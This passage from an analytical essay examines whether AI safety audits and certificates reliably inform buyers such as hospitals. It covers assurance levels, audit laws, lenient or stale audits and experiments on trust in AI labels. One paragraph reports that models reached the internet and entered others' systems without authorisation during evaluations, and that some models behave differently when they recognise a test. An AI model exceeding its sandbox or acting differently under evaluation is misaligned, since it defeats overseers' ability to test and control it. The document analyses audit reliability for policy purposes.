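The finding suggests another source of noise. If a platform awards its badge partly on the basis of ratings, a host who earns one may receive lower ratings and lose it without having changed anything. Buyers would then see equally good hosts, some with the badge and some without, which is the situation in which Shapiro and Vu expect sellers to profit. To test whether they do, a platform would have to compare prices and profits between places where its badge was equally strict but not equally reliable. The field studies of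 badges, audits and grades described above did not make that comparison.

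## What AI safety audits tell buyers, and where they err

The evidence from other industries lacks a comparison between certificates that are equally strict but differ in reliability, and AI auditing is too new to provide one. We can still ask whether AI audits make the kind of errors the theory requires. In the two-vendor example, sellers gained from errors that were random, independent across vendors, and limited to failing safe agents. Hospitals also knew the error rate.

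### What a hospital can look up

A hospital choosing an AI agent in late 2026 can find several kinds of published evidence, but little of it covers the product the hospital would install. Outside evaluators mostly test the general-purpose models that vendors build their agents on. Developers summarise the results in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that these summaries often left out the methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Most evaluators had only the access that any user has.

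People who rate whole companies also depend heavily on what those companies disclose. Wang et al. (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examine whether developers kept promises they made in 2023. Some of their recommendations address commitments that were too vague and the need for more public transparency. Even a good rating describes the developer's conduct, so the hospital still has to guess what that conduct means for a particular agent.

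A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is also about the organisation. It shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, not that its product passed a safety test. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports that an accounting firm was accredited in July to certify companies, presumably against this standard.

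AIUC-1 comes closer to what the hospital needs because it involves technical tests of AI agents. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and insurers can use it to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited products. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, launched a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over customers' data, and includes quarterly retesting. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits.

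A month later, BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first is worth advertising because a certificate raises a seller's price only while its rivals lack one.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to be assigned one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident people can be in its findings. At the lowest level, an auditor tests one system and takes most of what the company says on trust. At the highest, auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

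| Level | Length | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
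| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues cite, as one of its first examples, a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of the co-authors work at METR or AIUC and have an interest in more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how little an AAL-1 audit rules out.

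A higher level should mean a higher α, but nobody can convert one into the other. Brundage and colleagues list what auditors would miss at each level but don't estimate how often. To measure α, someone would have to recheck a sample of audits against the truth, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Without such checks, α for AI audits is unknown, and the 0.5 and 0.8 in the hospital examples are only illustrations.

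The cost estimates are more useful because they help show who would apply. With α at 0.5, a fee between $278 and $694 per hospital deterred developers of unsafe agents from applying. If auditing a vendor's agent cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, a vendor with 1,000 hospital customers would pay $300 to $600 per hospital, which is within that range. A vendor with 10,000 would pay only $30 to $60 per hospital, and every developer applies when the fee is below $130. Even an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be too cheap to deter a vendor of that size.

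### Promises and laws

In September 2026, leaders of six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the findings. The accord creates no legal obligations.

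The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will report to the board committees, so a hospital may never see what they find. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Buyers can't consult the government's own criteria either. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

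Illinois has gone further with SB 315. The law requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish, the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says in a summary that developers have 30 days to publish a redacted report.

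These audits cover less than a hospital might assume. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as checks on compliance with the section of the law about frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak plan could follow it faithfully and receive a good report. A hospital would also learn little from the audit about ordinary failures, such as an agent giving a patient the wrong dose.

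Other proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main ones. Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that also report to federal overseers. A California bill that offered certified developers a shield against lawsuits failed.

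Shapiro and Vu's result depends on developers of unsafe agents not taking the test. Large developers could not opt out under the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, and all six signatories of the accord have promised to hire an auditor. When every developer takes the test, errors raise profits only if buyers are implausibly loss-averse. Connecticut's pilot fits the theory better if developers there can choose whether to seek a certificate.

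### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the non-profit Fathom argues for independent verification organisations (IVOs), for which it has drafted model legislation. Governments would set the outcomes they want, and expert verifiers would work out how to test for them. Fathom argues that experts can keep standards up to date more easily than legislators can, and that a seal of approval would give safer companies an advantage over competitors. Certification would be voluntary, although a state could reward it with legal protection. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry.

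The seal may give developers less of an advantage than Fathom hopes, because if competitors all earned it, none could charge extra for it.

The Institute for Law & AI objects instead that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier with high standards could lose clients to one with lower standards. Some auditors share this worry. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, argues that rules for auditors would keep those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

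Experience in Gujarat supports the objection, since auditors there reported far more accurately once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Fathom's answer, revoking licences, might work if governments could tell which verifiers were lenient. To do that, they would need to recheck some of the verifiers' findings, which is much harder for an advanced AI system than measuring the smoke from a chimney.

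The Institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that accepted an unsafe developer on easy terms would have to pay the resulting claims, which is an advantage over a verifier who is paid the same whether or not the product later causes harm. But an insurer has no reason to worry about harm that never leads to a successful claim, and a hospital would learn little from knowing that a developer was insured unless it could also see the premium. Brundage and colleagues also mention that some insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies.

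Brundage and colleagues accept some payment of auditors by developers, with safeguards. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people who move between auditing and the industry to observe cooling-off periods. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay. Only AAL-1 was feasible when they wrote, so the audits buyers are likely to see first have the lightest independence requirements.

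### How the findings go wrong

AI products change after an audit. A vendor can alter an agent's instructions, filters or access to other software while keeping the same model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers often update their systems without letting evaluators test them again. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each month of changing so much that the old result is no guide to its safety. An accurate test would then have an α of 0.86 after three months and 0.54 after a year, so AIUC-1's quarterly retesting would be a large improvement on an annual audit. Brundage and colleagues go further and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

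Stale findings resemble the noise in Shapiro and Vu's model, because two vendors' updates may well be unrelated. But they don't help sellers, because an old certificate leaves hospitals unsure about the certified agent as well as the uncertified one. With b at 1, if an accurate test has aged to an α of 0.5 and changed agents are as likely to be safe as any other, each seller in the example earns $259 on average instead of $444. Sellers also earned $259 when every developer applied for a noisy test, because hospitals draw the same conclusions from stale results as from noisy ones.

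An audit can also be accurate but leave out what matters to the buyer. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while a riskier version runs elsewhere. A model that refuses harmful requests in a conversation may still help cause harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If a common standard overlooks something, such as a test for leaked records, the gap will affect every vendor certified under that standard.

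Safety tests can be faulty. Brundage and colleagues report that some standard benchmarks have quality problems, some test questions have already appeared in models' training, and some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. Developers have also misjudged how well their test environments were sealed off. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. An evaluator can hardly be sure what a test measured if the model was not confined to it, though these incidents don't prove that any safety finding was wrong. Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

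Auditors may disagree about the same product, as agencies that rate companies' environmental performance do. Brundage and colleagues note that standards are still at an early stage and that the success of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, depends on the testers' skill. A developer assigned a less skilful team by chance would pass more easily. This is probably the closest AI auditing comes to pure luck. But a developer that can choose its auditor or withhold an unfavourable report will turn much of that luck to its advantage, and buyers will see too many passes.

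Most of these faults produce false positives, since an AAL-1 auditor is likely to miss dangers. False negatives, the errors that sellers profited from in the worked example, are also less likely to reach buyers. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to correct factual errors and fix problems before publication, and a vendor whose safe agent failed by mistake would surely use it.

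### When both vendors suffer the same error

The example also assumed that the errors in the two vendors' audits were unrelated. They might be related if one auditor used the same tests on both agents, or if both vendors built their agents on the same model. Shapiro and Vu do not consider this case, but their pricing rule shows what would happen if both audits had exactly the same errors.

With q at 2/3, α at 0.5 and only safe developers applying, a safe agent still passes five times in six. But two safe agents now always get the same result, so errors no longer set them apart and the differentiation effect disappears.

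Loss aversion no longer matters to sellers either. If only one vendor has a certificate, the hospital can infer that the other agent is unsafe, because a safe one would have passed the same test. This leaves the hospital with no uncertainty, so the certified vendor charges $2,000 more than its rival whatever b is. Each vendor holds the only certificate 18.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% under accurate certification. Average profit before fees therefore falls from $444 to $370, whereas separate errors raised it to $463 when b was 1. The return to safety also falls, from $667 to $556.

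Partly shared errors can remove the sellers' gain. Suppose the two results share their errors in a quarter of markets and have independent errors in the rest, and hospitals can't tell which markets are which. With b at 1, average profit is then $444, the same as sellers earn from accurate certification. If errors are shared more often, sellers are better off with an accurate test. Using different auditors for the two vendors would make shared errors less common, though not if the auditors relied on the same benchmarks.

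### Lenient auditors and trusting buyers

Lenient audits create doubt about certified agents, which are the ones sellers want buyers to trust. Suppose an auditor passes every safe agent and one in three unsafe agents, and charges less than about $109, so that every developer applies. A certified agent then has a 6/7 chance of being safe, while an uncertified agent is certainly unsafe. Knowing this, a hospital with no loss aversion (b = 0) would pay $1,714 extra for a certified agent, but only $1,469 extra if b were 1. Loss aversion therefore makes these errors less profitable.

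Hospitals might not know how lenient the auditor is. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap: the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily produce one too. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger, and a busy purchasing manager might remember only that the product passed.

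If hospitals treat every certificate as proof of safety, they pay $2,000 extra for an agent when it is the only one certified. One time in seven, that agent is unsafe and no better than the uncertified one they could have had for nothing. The table compares this case with the others for b = 1. Profits are averages per seller before fees, and the hospital's surplus includes its disappointment.

| Certification | Seller's profit | Hospital's surplus | Purchases that are unsafe |
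|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $444 | $1,889 | 11.1% |
| Fails some safe agents, separate errors | $463 | $1,704 | 14.8% |
| Fails some safe agents, shared errors | $370 | $1,836 | 14.8% |
| Accurate when done, now out of date | $259 | $1,741 | 22.2% |
| Lenient, and hospitals know it | $254 | $1,889 | 18.5% |
| Lenient, and hospitals trust it fully | $346 | $1,667 | 18.5% |

Hospitals that know about the leniency lose nothing on average, because lower prices make up for the extra risk, but their patients are not compensated. When hospitals trust the auditor fully, vendors recover some of their lost profit at the hospitals' expense. They still earn less than under accurate certification, because both vendors have certificates more often.

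Developers with unsafe agents benefit from a lenient auditor whom hospitals trust. They earn $148 on average before the fee, compared with nothing under an accurate test. A safe developer's earnings fall from $667 to $444, so the advantage of having a safe agent drops from $667 to $296 before fees.

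## Whether AI buyers behave as the theory assumes

How much hospitals lose from a lenient auditor depends on whether they trust it. The case for noisy certification depends even more on how buyers respond to a certificate. It requires that the certificate change what buyers expect from an AI product, that they find out when the product falls short, and that they care enough about safety to pay for it. Some evidence supports each condition, but most of it comes from members of the public answering questions about hypothetical products.

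### What people expect from AI

People often judge a computer's mistakes harshly. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. A change in beliefs, rather than loss aversion, could explain much of it. A hospital that thinks its agent has a 67% chance of being safe should lower that estimate after a dangerous mistake, whether or not the hospital is loss-averse.

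People also generalise badly from what they see. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with problems that humans find hard, so a failure at something easy for a person damages their confidence too much. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected data on how people use a model's answer to one question to predict its answers to others. People's predictions follow regular patterns, but the models' performance doesn't match those predictions. When the stakes are high, more capable models can therefore do worse on the tasks people choose to give them.

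An audit covers a limited set of tasks, so its readers also have to generalise from those tasks to others. Shapiro and Vu assume that readers do this correctly and expect exactly the average quality that the certificate implies. But a purchasing manager who reads that an agent passed a difficult medical test may expect too much of it on simple questions about doses. The agent would then disappoint her more often than she had allowed for, and the price she agreed to pay would not reflect that.

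An experiment on loss aversion would have to separate the dislike of disappointment from such changes in belief. Researchers could ask buyers to value an agent that is certainly safe, one that is certainly unsafe, and one that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A buyer who cares only about averages would value the third agent halfway between the other two, and a loss-averse buyer would value it less. The experiments on algorithm aversion and generalisation did not include this comparison.

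*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a real-money experiment on 610 people recruited online. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) or share personal data with an AI system that would find them a basket worth 35. If the data leaked, they would pay 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, which made the AI basket worth 6 coins more than the standard one on average, but only about half of them chose the AI basket.

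Shapiro and Vu's formula would explain this if the typical participant had a b of about 0.95. The average shortfall is 0.7 × 0.3 × 30, or 6.3 coins, and weighting it by 0.95 cancels the 6-coin advantage. That b is close to the average in general research on loss aversion, but the experiment didn't isolate loss aversion. Participants who would have refused to buy at the higher price, as people often do when a seller takes most of the gains, had nothing to gain from the AI basket on average even if b was 0. Others may have disliked sharing their data.

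The same experiment suggests that the cause of a loss matters as well as its size. Some participants faced an identical gamble, except that a random draw instead of a data leak decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins. They reported feeling much less betrayed by an unlucky draw than others did by a leak. In Shapiro and Vu's utility function, equal shortfalls reduce utility equally, whatever caused them.

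### How buyers respond to AI labels

Labels for AI products often raise people's trust, at least in surveys. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Participants rated their trust in an AI system from 0 to 100, read about a label that independent auditors award, and then rated the same system with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. Because the same people gave both ratings, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and raised their second rating.

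De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. The largest of their three experiments had 846 participants, a sample designed to represent the UK population. On a scale from 1 to 7, intention to use an AI system averaged 4.04 with a label and 3.40 without one. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were higher.

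Their participants also rated a second system, which never had a label. People who had rated a labelled system gave the second one an average of 3.03, compared with 3.32 from people who had seen no labels. About a third of the label's advantage over an unlabelled competitor came from lower ratings of the competitor. In Shapiro and Vu's model, buyers also think less of a product without a certificate, but their opinion of it doesn't depend on whether its rival has one. Real buyers may not wonder why a product lacks a certificate until they see one on another product.

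Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change trust in AI systems, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. One explanation for such mixed results, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels work better for moderately trustworthy systems than for those at either extreme.

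In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an adviser to invest. Participants gave an average of about €51,700 to an AI adviser with no quality assurance, €54,500 to one with a certificate from a well-known testing agency and €56,000 to one with a mathematical proof of correct functioning. These differences were not statistically significant, and trust didn't rise either. The certificate's description warned that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, so participants who read it carefully had a reason to ignore the certificate.

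Tausch and colleagues then tested an idea close to Shapiro and Vu's, that failure hurts a product more when its certificate has raised people's hopes. Half the participants learned that their adviser had lost 3% a year for five years, and the rest that it had gained 10% a year. The bad news greatly reduced trust, but it didn't clearly hurt certified or verified AI advisers more than the others. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the certificate hadn't raised trust before the bad news. Ratings fall after Airbnb hosts and similar sellers gain certification, which is better evidence that certificates can set expectations, though it comes from other kinds of products.

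Any expectations a certificate creates may not last. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes an online study, with 644 people, of an AI system for identifying bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised users' trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects weakened after they had used the system. Hospitals that can judge an agent from experience may therefore rely on its certificate mainly for the first purchase.

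Higher trust doesn't necessarily mean people would pay more. Erlei and colleagues measured willingness to pay by letting participants bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round. The label could be worth no more than 15 coins to anyone, since that was the whole difference between the two baskets. People who had chosen the AI basket bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6.

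Loss aversion can't justify a bid above 15, since anyone could get 20 coins safely by choosing the standard basket, so this is weaker evidence of a strong demand for certainty than it seems. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30, so a habit of picking numbers near the middle might explain much of the result. They bid about as much to avoid a random surcharge as to avoid a leak. The label was also perfectly accurate, so the bids don't show how much less people would pay for one that was sometimes wrong.

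The bids raise doubt about whether buyers foresee their own disappointment. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins on average, while those who had lost the random draw hardly changed theirs. Perhaps the leak bothered participants more than they had expected. A hospital that underestimates how much a failure will hurt won't pay as large a premium for certainty as Shapiro and Vu's formula predicts.

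### Failures that nobody notices

Buyers can't be disappointed by a failure they don't notice. An AI system may invent a legal citation that nobody checks, or write software that fails only in unusual conditions. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples.

If a hospital notices only a fraction d of the unsafe agents it buys and feels no disappointment about the rest, the penalty for uncertainty in Shapiro and Vu's formula is multiplied by d, as if the hospital were less loss-averse. In the two-thirds example with b at 1, a little noise raises sellers' profits only if hospitals notice more than half of the unsafe agents. At an accuracy of 0.5, they have to notice more than 80%. An agent that gives slightly wrong advice to one patient in a thousand might go unnoticed much more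 than 20% of the time.

The hospital may still worry about failures it will never discover, which could lower its willingness to pay. If it worries in proportion to the chance that an agent is unsafe, this has the same effect as making an unsafe agent worth less. The price of a lone certificate then rises by the same percentage whether certification is accurate or noisy, as long as hospitals would still accept an uncertified agent for free. Sellers have a reason to prefer noisy certification only if not knowing whether an agent is safe is worse for the hospital than the average of knowing it is safe and knowing it is unsafe.

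Some evidence suggests that not knowing the odds makes AI buyers more cautious. Erlei and colleagues told some participants only that the risk was between 10% and 50%. In this group, 56% chose the AI basket when the only risk was a random surcharge, compared with 42% when choosing it put data about their preferences at risk and 34% when it put data such as their age and income at risk. When participants knew the chance was 30%, the type of risk made no difference. Hospitals don't know how often AI audits are wrong, so they may be similarly cautious, but this could lead them to pay less for certified agents as well as uncertified ones.

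A certificate could help buyers judge quality they can't observe, but only if they understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market with two AI vendors. Each chooses high or low quality, a high-quality vendor decides how much to spend on certification, and then both set prices. High quality means fewer errors, but it costs more to provide and makes the product slower. Certificates are always truthful, and buyers are not loss-averse. All buyers notice price and speed, but only some understand certificates.

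The hospital figures can illustrate Zhang and colleagues' result. Suppose a safe agent is worth $2,000 more than an unsafe one, but its slowness costs the hospital $200 and running it costs the vendor an extra $300. Hospitals also have preferences between vendors, unrelated to safety, worth up to $1,000. The table applies their formulas, leaving out the cost of certification. Both gains are averages per hospital in the market, before the cost of developing the safe agent.

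| Hospitals that understand certificates | Vendor's gain from being the only safe one | Society's gain from having one safe vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $750 |
| 50% | $181 | $868 |
| 100% | $625 | $1,063 |

If half of hospitals understand certificates and developing a safe agent costs $500 per hospital, neither vendor will develop one, although society would gain $868. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap and attribute it to buyers' limited understanding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the last row still shows a gap when every hospital understands certificates. A safe vendor has to keep its price low enough to win customers from its rival, so some of the benefit goes to hospitals.

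Even so, raising understanding from 50% to 100% in this model adds $444 to the vendor's reward for safety. In the two-vendor example from Shapiro and Vu's model, an accuracy of 0.5 added only $28. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a certifier who wants to reward safety would probably do better to make its reports easier to understand than to make them less reliable.

Labels for AI systems could be much better. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the criteria behind their label. Eleven found that the definition of "security" matched their own, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction". Some also pointed out that the label left out the AI system's accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified an AI system, but understood these seals least.

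Buyers in Zhang and colleagues' model draw no conclusions from a missing certificate, whereas those in Shapiro and Vu's model reason correctly about why a seller might not have one. Real buyers probably fall between the two. Those who don't understand certificates will pay no extra for a certified agent, however strongly they dislike disappointment.

### Why organisations pay for safety

A company that builds AI into its business, often called a deployer, may care about safety because accidents cost it money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency may then train the chatbot further with its own data or pay the developer of the underlying language model to make it safer.

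In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing deployers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each further batch helps less than the last. Only the deployers pay for accidents, but the provider still has some reason to prevent them because it can charge more for a safer model.

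Competition leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each one wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little by the same standard. Under a subscription fee, a provider with half of the bargaining power gets about half of what each deployer gains from the model, so it ignores the other half when it decides how much to invest. The deployers would benefit if they all paid the provider to invest more, but negotiating separately doesn't lead them to do so.

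Tsoy's model gives a reason to expect organisations to pay for safety, but it doesn't support noisy certification. Deployers in the model consider the average cost of accidents and have no particular dislike of bad surprises, so b is 0. Two vendors competing for such buyers earn more under accurate certification.

Whether real organisations are loss-averse is less clear. A hospital with many contracts should worry less about one disappointing agent, as the earlier calculations about combining risks showed. But individuals make its decisions, and professional experience doesn't necessarily make people less loss-averse. In 2005, Michael Haigh and John List found that professional futures traders in Chicago bet less when they saw their results more often, as loss aversion predicts, and that this effect was stronger than among students. The traders chose for themselves in an experiment, so this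 doesn't show how a purchasing department would behave.

A purchasing manager who fears blame might act as if her organisation were loss-averse, because choosing a certified product protects her if something goes wrong. Suppose she would pay $400 of the hospital's money to avoid being blamed for an unsafe agent, and nobody would blame her if the agent had a certificate. If certification is accurate, an uncertified agent is certainly unsafe, so the extra amount she would pay for a certified one rises from $2,000 to $2,400. At an accuracy of 0.5, an uncertified agent has a 75% chance of being unsafe, and the extra amount rises from $1,500 to $1,800.

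Fear of blame therefore raises both price differences by a fifth. When b is 0, each vendor's average profit before fees is $533 under accurate certification and $444 under noisy certification, so vendors still prefer accurate certification. An organisation that insists on certificates may be protecting its managers from blame, so its insistence is not good evidence that it dislikes uncertainty in the way Shapiro and Vu's model requires.

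Direct evidence on professional buyers of AI would be more useful than evidence on traders. Scharowski, de Almeida, Tausch and their colleagues all recruited members of the public. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professionals who buy AI advisers for banks may respond differently, because they can better understand what a certificate or proof means.

Individual users may want safety without wanting to pay for it. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between hypothetical health chatbots. The women preferred a chatbot whose answers were always correct, but the researchers recommend free access to attract users. If most users expect a chatbot to be free, its developer can't charge them more for a certified version, although certification might still bring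 in users or advertising income.

### Harm to people who didn't buy the product

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the organisation that buys an AI system, the person who uses it and the person it harms are often different. For example, a hospital buys an agent, a nurse uses it, and a patient suffers if its advice is wrong. The hospital may care about its patients, but it will not pay to prevent harm it neither bears nor takes into account.

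This strengthens the case against noisy certification. In the two-vendor example with b at 1, reducing accuracy from 1 to 0.5 increases the vendors' combined gain by $37 per hospital and leads an additional 3.7% of hospitals to buy an unsafe agent. If each unsafe agent does $1,000 of harm to patients and others that the hospital ignores, that harm also averages $37 per hospital, in addition to the hospital's own loss.

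If hospitals were liable for such harm, they would consider it when deciding how much to pay. An unsafe agent is worth $1,000 to the hospital, so a hospital that expected to pay more than this in damages would refuse an agent it knew to be unsafe, even for free. At an accuracy of 0.5, an uncertified agent still has a 25% chance of being safe. A hospital with b at 0 would refuse it only if the expected damages from an unsafe agent exceeded $2,000, but one with b at 1 would refuse it once they exceeded $1,200. Here, loss aversion protects patients by making the hospital less willing to accept an agent that might be unsafe.

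Another advantage of liability is that it doesn't depend on buyers understanding certificates. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it directly makes low quality less profitable for vendors. But they acknowledge that it may be difficult to trace harm to a particular provider or to distinguish a faulty product from misuse. Patients also won't sue if they never learn that an AI agent caused their injury.

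The most serious harms are the least likely to affect what buyers pay. Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers, which an extension considers. A deployer can't lose more than it owns, so even strict liability wouldn't make it take full account of a much larger disaster. If criminals could use a hospital's agent to attack a power grid, the damage might far exceed what the hospital, the vendor and the auditor could pay between them. The hospital's willingness to pay for a certificate would reflect only the damage it expected to bear.
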